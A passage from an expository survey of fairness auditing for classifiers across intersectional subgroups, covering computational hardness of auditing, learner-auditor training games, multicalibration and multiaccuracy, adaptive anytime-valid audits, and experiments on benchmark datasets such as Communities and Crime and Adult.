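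They are also wary of general-purpose optimization software. Commercial solvers can often search large sets of groups quickly, partly because they use shortcuts and rounding, but these can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. An auditor would read that result as proof that the system is fair.

### What no fast auditor can do

The equivalence also implies that auditing is hard, since agnostic learning is very hard even for simple classes. One such class is conjunctions, learning theory's term for intersectional groups such as Black women over 40. Another is linear thresholds, or halfspaces, which are groups of people whose weighted score exceeds a cutoff. Kearns and colleagues conclude that for both classes there are populations on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They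 obtain the same result for cutoffs on polynomial scores.

Their theorem relies on unnamed "standard complexity-theoretic intractability assumptions." *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) gives a more specific hardness result for conjunctions, which it calls monomials. Even if some conjunction matches almost all of the labels, finding a halfspace that matches noticeably more than half of them is NP-hard. Every conjunction is also a halfspace, so finding a conjunction that matches that many labels is at least as hard.

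In auditing terms, a system might accept almost exactly the people outside one particular intersection of attributes, which is close to the largest violation possible. A fast auditor could still fail to find any conjunction or halfspace with a noticeable violation. The only assumption is that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. (For auditors that use random sampling, the assumption is slightly stronger, namely that randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy.)

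That result doesn't rule out an auditor that reports a group of some more complicated form. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that matching the best halfspace is hard whatever form the learner's predictions take, assuming that certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and one such problem is finding an approximately shortest line between two grid points. Earlier results of this kind mostly relied on assumptions that particular problems are hard on average, such as variants of Uriel Feige's hypothesis about random logic formulas.

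These theorems describe how the difficulty grows, but many audits are too small for that to matter. A computer can check all the combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes almost instantly, and all 387 million combinations of 18 attributes in a reasonable time. With 40 attributes there are about 12 quintillion combinations, which is far too many to check. But only 82,241 of them involve three attributes or fewer, so an auditor can check all of those, though this would miss a pattern like the parity rule on four or more attributes. For an audit by race, sex and age band, having too few people in each cell is a much bigger obstacle than having too little computing power.

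### Better-behaved data

Hardness theorems often depend on strange populations that an auditor would never encounter. Hsu and colleagues therefore ask whether auditing is easier when the attributes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions.

When the groups are homogeneous halfspaces, an algorithm can find one whose gap is within 2ε of the largest. A homogeneous halfspace is a linear threshold whose boundary passes through the center of the population, so it always contains exactly half of the people. For any fixed ε, the time and data the algorithm needs are polynomial in the number of attributes, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. If the exponent were as low as 1/ε, an audit with 20 attributes and ε = 0.1 would need about ten trillion cases. The algorithm also cannot find a small minority that the system treats badly, because every group it considers is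 half of the population.

Hsu and colleagues' method avoids the reweighting step, which would change the distribution of the data and violate the Gaussian assumption. Among groups of the same size, the violation depends directly on prediction accuracy, whatever the base rate. An auditor can therefore find the best and worst predictors for each size in turn. For groups containing between 10% and 90% of the population, 160 steps keep the loss from skipping intermediate sizes to 0.01. But each step needs a good learning algorithm for that size, and Hsu and colleagues had a sufficiently accurate one only for groups of exactly half the population.

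For halfspaces in general, they prove that no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee to find even a tiny fraction of the largest violation, or even reliably tell whether a violation exists. The proof constructs a system that uses a hidden direction in the space of attributes. The system divides the population into thin bands along that direction and accepts people in alternate bands, with a little noise. The decisions look like coin flips to anyone who does not know the direction. But some halfspaces have boundaries that fall partway through the pattern, so the accepted and rejected bands do not quite cancel out, which leaves a violation. This violation shrinks slowly as the number of attributes grows.

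This theorem assumes that Learning With Errors takes close to exponential time to solve. Learning With Errors is the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations with a secret solution from random numbers, and cryptographers base encryption schemes on its difficulty.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness to the half-population groups. Under the same assumption, it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whose error shrinks faster than roughly one over the square root of the logarithm of the number of attributes. This is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which works for a fixed error, but it leaves limited room to improve that algorithm, even for the easiest kind of group on the most convenient kind of data.

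Most real protected attributes are categories, such as race and sex, and do not follow a bell curve. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that conjunctions are more natural for auditing, but leave stronger guarantees for them to future work. They note, however, that an auditor can test whether a dataset has the properties the algorithm needs.

### The refuted hypothesis

None of the results above assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), so some hardness results elsewhere in computer science that relied on it are no longer supported.

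The result about conjunctions depends only on P differing from NP, so it is unaffected. An algorithm can be faster than exponential without running in polynomial time. For example, 2^√n is sub-exponential, but with 10,000 variables it still means 2^100 steps. Feige's hypothesis, in its original form, also rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

The assumptions about lattices and Learning With Errors are separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and refuting that hypothesis does not contradict them. But the results on Gaussian data need Learning With Errors to take close to exponential time, so they are more vulnerable than the result about conjunctions. A Learning With Errors problem becomes longer when rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, so a slightly sub-exponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily give a sub-exponential algorithm for Learning With Errors, though a much faster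 3-SAT algorithm could.

### Auditing by asking questions

So far the auditor has had a large dataset of decisions. But outside auditors often have only the right to question a company about its model, and each question takes time and may reveal trade secrets. Ajarra and Basu (2026) designed an audit for this situation in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*.

The auditor starts with a known partition, such as men and women, and sends the company one person from each group. The company reports only the difference between the two decisions. The answer is +1 if it would lend only to the man, 0 if it would treat them alike, and −1 if it would lend only to the woman. The average answer equals the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates however the auditor pairs people up, as long as the people from each group are representative of it.

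To ask fewer questions, the auditor keeps a list of candidate rules, called bias probes, that describe how the answer might depend on the pair. Each answer eliminates the candidates that conflict with it, and the auditor then asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree. With probability 1 − δ, the final probe is guaranteed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of pairs.

The number of questions depends on two measures of how complex the list of candidates is. The first is the Daniely-Shwartz dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension. The second is the "star number", the largest number of pairs the auditor might have to check one by one because each is the only pair on which some candidate differs from a reference rule. If these measures are 5 and 10, respectively, and ε and δ are both 0.05, the formulas give a pool of 188 pairs and about 72 questions, ignoring constant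 factors. Estimating the gap from a plain random sample takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε², whereas the pool here grows only with 1/ε.

Ajarra and Basu also consider a company that falsifies some answers. Their auditor replaces each question with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. Suppose the company falsifies an answer with a probability of at most 20%, and a similar question has a different true answer 10% of the time. The auditor then needs about 83 questions in place of each of the original 72, or roughly 6,000 in total. The guarantee holds only if these two sources of error together affect fewer than half of the answers. More generally, a developer who knows how an audit works can prepare for it.

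This method reduces the work of an audit and protects the company's model, but it does not search for unlisted subgroups. If the partition is men and women, the main result is the gap between them. The probes can also show how the gap varies with a feature such as income or age, so an auditor might notice that it is concentrated among older applicants. To measure how the model treats Black women, the auditor would have to include them as a group in the partition from the start.

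### Searching and stopping as the results come in

Many people who test AI systems write 10 to 50 cases, look at the failures, write more cases like them, and stop when they feel they have seen enough. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. Someone who keeps checking a p-value and stops once it is significant will eventually seem to find a problem in a good system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that remain valid under this kind of search.

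The auditor can replace the p-value with a bet. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and claims that the system's accuracy falls below a threshold in some subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. In each round, the auditor chooses a subgroup to bet on, draws a case from it and has someone score the system's answer. Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets that the accuracy is 60%. Each correct answer multiplies the money by 0.60/0.83, or about 0.72, and each error multiplies it by 0.40/0.17, or about 2.35. If the true accuracy is 83%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the auditor can expect no profit.

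If no subgroup falls below the threshold, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how the auditor chooses cases or when the auditor stops. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that some subgroup does fall below it. If the auditor has found a group with 60% accuracy, the money takes about 20 cases to reach that level at its average growth rate.

It is harder to show that a system passes an audit than to show that it fails. Zhou and colleagues set up a second test for this, which assumes that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a set limit of m cases and then keep sampling from failing subgroups. The system passes only if there is enough evidence against this assumption. They prove that before case m, no valid test can pass a system with a probability higher than the test's false alarm rate, because an adaptive auditor might still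 find a failing subgroup.

One experiment added failures on chemistry questions to a simulated system that answers hard science questions. An auditor who knew where the failures were needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect them. Auditors that learned as they went needed more cases, but did much better than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. Those with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing subgroup. These systems did pass that particular audit, but anyone who took the result as a certificate of good performance in every subgroup would be misled.

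They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the best adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without being told which category a case belonged to. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

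The claim under test is stricter than it may look, because it covers every subgroup above the minimum size, however oddly defined. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and the input alone determines when it errs. The 1% of cases it gets wrong and another 4% that it gets right together form a subgroup with 5% of cases and 80% accuracy, which is a failure by this definition. An auditor can profit from such a subgroup only by identifying its members before seeing the scores, so the bet again tests whether someone can predict the system's behavior.

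Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit certifies the whole system if the auditor's strategy is sure to eventually find a failing subgroup when one exists. Such strategies exist, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes. If a system had the hidden bands that Hsu and colleagues constructed, its results would look like coin flips to a polynomial-time auditor, and no realistic budget would be large enough to find the failing subgroup.

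## Training methods that cover many subgroups

When an audit finds a badly treated subgroup, the developer can retrain the model to treat it better. The new model may then treat another subgroup badly, so the developer has to audit again. In 2017 two research teams independently turned this cycle into training methods. Kearns and colleagues equalize error rates or acceptance rates across a large group class. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) instead correct a model's scores until they are accurate in every group (*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*).

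### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between two programs. The learner proposes a classifier, and the auditor names the subgroup with the largest weighted violation. If that violation exceeds the permitted amount γ, the learner pays a penalty:

learner's cost = error rate + C × (weighted violation of the named group − γ)

C controls how heavily violations count. The learner chooses classifiers to make the cost small, and the auditor chooses groups to make it large.

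The learner often cannot satisfy the auditor with a single classifier. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, but one wrongly flags 30% of older people and 10% of younger people, while the other does the reverse. Whichever one the learner picks, the auditor can point to an age group with too high a rate. But picking one of the two at random for each case, with equal probability, gives both groups an expected false positive rate of 20%. The method therefore outputs a randomized classifier, which chooses with equal probability among all the classifiers the learner played. The drawback is that two identical people can get different decisions.

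The two programs' average strategies approach an equilibrium, in which neither program can gain by changing its strategy. If C is 100 and neither can gain more than 0.01, the error rate is within two percentage points of that of the best randomized classifier that meets the fairness condition, and no weighted violation exceeds γ by more than about 0.01. When γ is 0.01, a violation can therefore be about twice the permitted size.

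The learner can lower the penalty by wrongly flagging more people outside the group the auditor has singled out, which helps nobody. Suppose the auditor puts its full weight on a group that contains 20% of the truly negative cases, because the group's false positive rate is too high. With C at 10, the value in the experiments, each false positive inside the group adds as much to the learner's loss as nine ordinary errors, while each one outside the group reduces the loss by as much as an ordinary error would add. This happens because the penalty compares the group's rate with the overall rate, so raising everyone else's rate also closes the gap. The learner responds to the average of the auditor's past choices, so these values are usually less extreme.

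### The provable version and the practical one

Both versions of the algorithm rely on two oracles, subroutines assumed to always return the best answer. The learner's oracle finds the classifier in its class with the lowest total error when each mistake has its own weight. The auditor's oracle finds the group with the largest violation, which is as hard as weak agnostic learning. The guarantees therefore apply only if someone can supply a subroutine for a problem known to be intractable in the worst case.

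In the version with provable guarantees, the learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round it adds up the losses from all earlier rounds, adds random noise, and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The noise stops the learner from swinging predictably between extremes. Over many rounds, its average loss comes close to that of the best single classifier in hindsight, which is enough to bring the average of play close to equilibrium.

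The number of rounds is polynomial but large. For 2,000 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 66 billion rounds, each with many calls to the learner's oracle.

The practical version uses Fictitious Play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It adds no noise and needs only one oracle call per player per round. Even with perfect oracles, it is only known to reach equilibrium in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. In the experiments, most runs had largely leveled off after about 6,000 rounds.

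Those experiments also replaced the oracles with linear regressions. The learner predicts the loss for each label and picks the label with the lower predicted loss. The auditor runs the same procedure on the protected attributes alone. If the auditor's regression fails to detect a group, as it would in Example 1.1, training does not penalize the learner for unfairness to that group. A low violation at the end of training therefore covers only the groups that the regression could detect.

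### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Scores are multicalibrated on a class of groups if, within every group in the class, about a fraction v of the people who receive a score of v turn out positive.

The exact definition needs a tolerance α and a division of the scores into bands. For each group, the average score in each band must be within α of the average true probability, except in bands that hold only a tiny part of the group. With a tolerance of 0.1 and bands 0.1 wide, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt bands that hold less than 1% of a group. They also exclude groups below a minimum size.

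Their algorithm repairs one set of people at a time:

1. Start with any scores, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. Search for a group and a score band in which the average residual, the true rate minus the score, is larger than α in either direction.
3. Add that residual to the score of everyone in the group and band, then return to step 2. Stop when the search finds nothing.

The repairs have to end, because each one makes the scores more accurate. Suppose the set contains a share m of the population and has an average residual r. If p is a person's true probability and x is their score, adding r to the scores changes each squared error from (p − x)² to (p − x − r)², a change of −2r(p − x) + r². The average of p − x over the set is r, so the average change is −2r² + r² = −r². The mean squared error over the whole population therefore falls by m × r².

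If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25. Suppose the smallest group is 5% of the population, and the tolerance and bands are 0.1 as before. The smallest set the algorithm would repair is then 0.05% of the population, and repairing it lowers the squared error by at least 0.000005, so the algorithm can make at most 50,000 repairs. Residuals estimated from a sample are slightly off, which raises this limit by a constant factor. The finished predictor is the original score plus the list of repairs, and the limit on the list's length depends on the tolerance and the minimum group size, not on the number of groups in the class.

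Multicalibration is less prone to the gaps between subgroups that optimizing under parity constraints can create. When a developer requires equal acceptance rates by race and by sex, the most accurate rule that complies may produce worse results for some combinations of race and sex. A multicalibration repair improves accuracy in the set it touches and changes no one else's score, so an algorithm optimized for accuracy gains nothing by working around it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing model has a multicalibrated version whose squared error is less than 6α higher.

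### Four repairs

Suppose a population consists of four groups of equal size, and the share of people who would repay a loan is 20% among Black women, 60% among Black men, 60% among white women and 20% among white men. A lender gives everyone a score of 0.4. The overall repayment rate is 40% for women, for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so the score is perfectly calibrated for both sexes and both races, but it is wrong by 0.2 in each of the four subgroups.

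If the group class contains only the four marginal groups, the algorithm stops without making any repairs. If the class also contains the four cells, the algorithm finds a residual of +0.2 or −0.2 in each one. Each cell is a quarter of the population, so repairing it lowers the squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
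| True rate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Starting score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Lower Black women by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Raise Black men by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Raise white women by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Lower white men by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the first correction needs an intersectional group. The errors were hidden because they canceled out, so correcting one group's score exposes the others. Once Black women have a score of 0.2, the only women left at 0.4 are white women, 60% of whom would repay, so a calibration test on women alone now fails. A test on Black applicants also fails, because the only ones left at 0.4 are Black men. After those two errors are corrected, the only white applicants left at 0.4 are white men, so a test on white applicants fails too.

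### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because it requires only that each group's average residual be close to zero, without dividing the group by score. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, and a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average score is correct, so the model is multiaccurate on this group, but it violates calibration because only about half of the people with a score of 1 will repay, as will about half of those with a score of 0.

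The weaker requirement is easier to add to a model that someone else built. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, assume that a client has a small set of labeled cases and can query a commercial model but cannot see inside it. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the commercial model's errors. If the simple model predicts those errors, the algorithm adjusts the scores to correct them and repeats the process, ideally with fresh data.

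The algorithm also searches separately among cases the original model scored above one half and those it scored below, since the two kinds of mistake may have different causes. This helps preserve accuracy where the original model was already good. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" property, meaning that if the original model had a low error rate on a subgroup the auditor can identify, the repaired model's error rate there cannot rise much. The learner–auditor game lacks this property because it can close a gap by making other people's results worse.

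The developer does not always need to know who belongs to which group. Multiaccuracy Boost can help Black women without race or sex as inputs if other features correlate with them. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) considers developers who can only guess group membership. Correcting the scores for the guessed groups lowers the upper limit on their error for the real groups, although the actual error may still be hard to determine.

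### Small groups and rare outcomes

Multiaccuracy, as Kim and colleagues define it, gives small groups little protection because, like the weighted violation, it divides a group's total error by the size of the whole population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by averaging error within each group, but they then need enough labeled cases from each group to estimate its rate.

Rare outcomes are a separate problem. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 4% risk of a complication for one group of patients, whose true risk is 6%, and an 80% risk for another group, whose true risk is 82%. Ordinary multicalibration treats both errors as gaps of two percentage points. Proportional multicalibration divides each gap by the predicted risk, which gives 50% for the first group and 2.5% for the second. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) credits the idea to La Cava and colleagues (2023) and describes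 a variant that adds a small constant to the score before dividing, so that scores near zero do not dominate. Proportional multicalibration protects groups with low rates, whatever their size, but does little for a small group with a high rate.

Estimating a rate from a few people is difficult under any of these definitions. O'Neill and Costello (2026) point out in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that a repair based on a few cases may only fit noise. A group's observed repayment rate is 0% whether none of 3 people repaid or none of 100 did. The standard Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior is (K + 1)/(N + 2) for K positives among N people, which gives 20% for the group of 3 and about 1% for the group of 100.

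They also show that nonwhite people are more exposed in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from census records. They group together people who match on every recorded attribute, and find that 37% of the nonwhite people are in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people.

Their alternative classifier tests whether its predictions are statistically consistent with the evidence for every subgroup, and makes no prediction when neither label fits. For example, if 50 of 100 identical people are positive, labeling them all positive or all negative would contradict the data. This problem comes from requiring a yes-or-no answer, since a score of 0.5 would describe all 100 people correctly.

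### One predictor for many purposes

People who use the same score may have different goals. Suppose one lender loses three units when it rejects someone who would have repaid and one unit when it accepts someone who defaults. It should accept anyone whose chance of repaying is above 25%. A second lender loses one unit either way, so its cutoff should be 50%.

With the flat score of 0.4 from the four-cell example, the first lender accepts everyone and loses an average of 0.6 units per applicant. The second rejects everyone and loses 0.4. After the four repairs, both accept only Black men and white women, and the average loss falls to 0.5 for the first lender and 0.3 for the second. Neither lender had to retrain the model or tell the developer its costs.

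*Omnipredictors* (2021) generalizes this. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that each user can adapt, with a simple adjustment, to their own loss function, the formula that measures how bad each mistake is. The adjusted predictor does nearly as well on that loss as the best rule in some comparison class, even one trained specifically for it. The paper proves that a suitably multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for every convex loss that changes smoothly enough with the action taken.

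The proof compares the predictor with any rule in the comparison class. Multicalibration means that, among people with the same score, the rule's average output is almost the same for those who turn out positive and those who turn out negative. The rule's output therefore adds almost no useful information about them beyond the score, and replacing it with its average can barely raise a convex loss. That average is a single action for everyone with that score, and the user can already choose the best such action.

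*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that requires only multiaccuracy and calibration over the whole population, even for losses that are not convex. This weakens the case for using multicalibration to make good decisions in general. A developer who only wants to serve many users can choose a less demanding method whose predictions need not be calibrated within each subgroup.

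### The cost in data and computing

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how much data multicalibration needs, up to logarithmic factors. It proves that when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, keeping the total calibration error in the worst group to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ samples, and that this many are enough. Calibrating only for the population as a whole takes on the order of 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data with many groups, compared with about four times for the whole population alone.

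| | Growth rate | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration for the whole population | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, best earlier method without randomness | 1/ε⁶ | 64 million |
| Multicalibration, original 2017 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |

The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they indicate how the methods compare rather than how many records a developer would need.

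Calibration for the whole population needs few samples because predicting the average rate for everyone achieves it. The lower bound for multicalibration uses about 1/ε types of people, whose true rates rise step by step, and a small set of groups that cut across the types. A predictor can be calibrated on all these groups only if it is nearly right about most of the types. If the list of groups is fixed, the number of samples needed goes back to growing as 1/ε², because the developer can estimate a rate for each combination of memberships, although ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

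Until June 2026, every method that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced a randomized predictor. Two identical applicants could therefore get different scores by chance, which is awkward for a fairness method. The randomness also makes the system harder to audit. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) remove the randomness from the predictions without needing more data, apart from logarithmic factors.

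Flipping each coin once and keeping the result does not always preserve calibration. In the paper's example, half the population never has a positive outcome and the other half always does. A randomized predictor gives each person in the first half a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 with probability 1/3, and it swaps these probabilities for the second half. One third of the people who receive 1/3 turn out positive, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if everyone in the same half gets the same fixed score, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

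The algorithm limits randomness where it would do damage. It first estimates the true rate for each kind of person and forms a confidence interval, which is narrow for common kinds and wide for rare ones. The randomized predictor may use only scores near that interval. Common kinds of people then get almost the same score whatever the random draw, and for rare kinds the effects of fixing the random choices roughly average out.

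Omniprediction requires less data than multicalibration. Building an omnipredictor through multicalibration takes a lot of data, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), and Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that multicalibration is strictly harder. Methods that build an omnipredictor directly need data that grows only as 1/ε², multiplied by a measure of how complex the losses and comparison rules are. Noarov and Roth also achieve this without randomized predictions.

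The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but an algorithm that checks groups one by one takes time proportional to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a fast weak agnostic learner can replace this search, and that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, just as auditing is. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives algorithms that are fast whenever a related online learning problem can be solved fast. This lets developers reuse existing software, but the problem is still hard in the worst case.

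Reusing the same data for every repair can also lead the algorithm to repair noise, because each repair changes which people share a score, and the next set to check therefore depends on earlier results. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the information the algorithm gets from the data. It submits its current average score for a set and receives either confirmation that the score is close enough or a deliberately noisy estimate of the true rate. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, note that the worst group in the training data may not be the worst in held-out data. They bound the expected difference between training and held-out multicalibration error in terms of how much the model's predictions reveal about which cases it trained on. The bound has no explicit term for the number of groups.

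Sometimes outcomes are missing, as when a hospital has a list of patients diagnosed with a disease and a large sample of people nobody has tested. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate residuals from such data. Suppose 10% of the population has the disease, and older women with a score of 0.2 make up 6% of the diagnosed patients but 2% of the population. Then 0.1 × 6% = 0.6% of the population are older women with that score who have the disease. Their true rate is 0.6/2 = 30%, so the score is ten points too low. The calculation requires an accurate overall disease rate and diagnosed patients who are representative of everyone with the disease. If doctors miss the disease more often in older women, the estimate for them will be too low.

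### What remains open to gaming

A multicalibrated score can still be wrong for groups outside the chosen class of groups, just as a classifier with parity in every listed cell can still be unfair to part of a cell. The developer usually chooses the class, the recorded attributes and the minimum group size, and any of these choices can leave a group unchecked.

A developer can game an approximate test more subtly by spreading a group's scores over many values. Suppose the test permits an error equal to 1% of the population at each score value. If a group makes up 10% of the population, the developer could give its members fifty different scores, each used for only 0.2% of the population. No score value could then exceed the limit, even if every score in the group were completely wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues anticipated this trick and block it by measuring the average error among people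 who share a score. The newer work on sample sizes also blocks it, by adding up the errors across all score values.

Multicalibration does not always rule out coarse scores. Suppose half the people in a neighborhood would certainly repay a loan and half certainly would not, and a lender gives all of them a score of 0.5. The score is calibrated for the neighborhood, but if the lender's cutoff is 0.6, it rejects every reliable borrower there. Multicalibration detects this only if one of the groups it checks separates the two halves. A lender that never collects the information needed to separate them can pass without falsifying anything. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) warns that a small calibration error does not imply high accuracy, and looks for collections of groups on which multicalibration would guarantee accuracy.

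Finally, a multicalibrated score does not equalize acceptance rates or error rates. After the four repairs, the lender's scores are exactly right in every cell. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else, which is the rule in Example 1.1. Each marginal group has a false positive rate of 33%, but the rate is 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men. This is fairness gerrymandering by the standard of Kearns and colleagues. The repairs produced it, since the lender would have rejected everyone with the flat score and the same cutoff.

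Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not always a sign of discrimination. In one example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were excellent, but on days that turned out sunny, A's forecast had given a much higher chance of rain than B's. Nobody could have identified those days in advance, so equalizing the errors would have made the forecasts worse.

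The argument is convincing for weather and for their other example, a genetic disease much more common in one population. It is weaker for loans, where a group's lower repayment rate may result from past discrimination. They concede that preferential treatment may be appropriate then, and suggest research on applying an error-rate correction to a multicalibrated score. The developer would still have to decide which groups the correction should cover. Correcting for marginal groups alone would leave the lender's rule unchanged, because those groups already have equal error rates.

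## Experiments on benchmark datasets

A fairness constraint may allow a model to treat some subgroups badly, but trained models may not do so in practice. To find out how often they do, researchers have trained classifiers on public datasets and searched the decisions for subgroups with large violations. They found violations on most of the datasets, though some were too small to matter. The results for scores are more encouraging. On tabular data, a well-trained model is often about as well calibrated in the subgroups researchers check as a model that has gone through multicalibration.

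### Predicting crime in 1,994 communities

Kearns and colleagues ran their first experiment on Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 US communities that combines 1990 census data, a 1990 police survey and 1995 crime figures. Their classifiers used 122 features to predict whether a community was in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive was a lower-crime community labeled high-crime. The researchers treated 18 features as protected, including the racial makeup of the residents and of the police force. Every set of communities that scored above a cutoff on some weighted sum of these 18 features counted as a subgroup.

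By tightening the limit on the weighted violation, they obtained classifiers ranging from one with about 12% error and a violation of 0.025 to one with about 21% error in which the auditor found no violation. Labeling every community low-crime would also avoid any violation, because it produces no false positives, but its error would be 30%.

A violation of 0.025 here corresponds to about 50 more or 50 fewer false positives in the worst subgroup than expected at the overall rate. Removing that violation led to about 180 additional wrong predictions.

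All these results are in-sample: the researchers measured error and fairness on the same records they used for training. They treated the 1,994 communities as the whole population, which is reasonable for testing whether the algorithm works but gives little evidence about new cases. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of lower-crime communities, and a subgroup contains half of the lower-crime communities. Even if the classifier treats the subgroup like everyone else, the measured violation would typically be off by about 0.003 in a sample this small. The largest violation among many subgroups could be several times that by chance. The original violation of 0.025 is probably too large to be noise, but a classifier with no violation on the training records could still have one on new records.

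### Marginal constraints on four datasets

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether ordinary marginal constraints would have been enough, which the first experiment had not done. They compared their algorithm with one by Agarwal and colleagues that equalizes false positive rates only across groups defined by a single attribute, then ran the same subgroup auditor on the classifiers from both methods.

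| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Effect of marginal constraints on the worst subgroup violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | Reduced it, but much less than subgroup constraints |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | Reduced it almost as much as subgroup constraints |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3 | Reduced it, but much less than subgroup constraints |
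| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | No consistent effect |

On Communities and Crime, the subgroup method reduced the violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005 but raised the error from 12% to 16%. The worst subgroup's excess false positives fell from about 52 to fewer than 10, while the method made about 80 more errors. The first experiment suggests that removing the last few would add about 100 more errors, so most of the benefit comes from the part of the repair that adds fewer errors per false positive removed.

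The paper mostly plots the violations that the marginal method left, without giving their exact sizes. For Student, however, it reports that the marginal method never got the violation below 0.002 and raised the error by more than three percentage points. The subgroup method reached zero while raising the error by about two points. The difference in violation is small, since 0.002 among 396 students is less than one false positive.

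Marginal constraints are sometimes enough, as they were on the Law School dataset. Law School has only four protected attributes, but that alone does not seem to explain the result, since Kearns and colleagues point out that Adult has even fewer and the methods still differed greatly on it.

On every dataset except Student, tightening the marginal constraints also reduced the worst subgroup violation, though by less than the subgroup method did. In the worked example with four groups of applicants, the marginal constraints produced the gerrymandered rule, but in these experiments the unconstrained classifiers already had gaps between subgroups. The study is therefore good evidence that passing marginal tests does not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups, but much weaker evidence that optimizing for those tests creates the harm.

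The comparison also put the marginal method at a disadvantage. That method needs discrete groups, so the researchers split each continuous attribute at its mean. The auditor could use any cutoff on any weighted combination of attributes. On Communities and Crime, where attributes such as the share of Black residents are continuous, some of the remaining violation may come from these coarse splits rather than from intersections of groups.

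The researchers discarded most of the records in Adult and Law School to get roughly equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so the experiments did not cover the original base rates, which strongly affect false positive rates. Training was also unstable on some datasets, and on Adult the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. A few classifiers from the marginal method beat the best ones from the subgroup method on both error and subgroup fairness, which could not happen if both methods searched perfectly.

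### Better searches find larger violations

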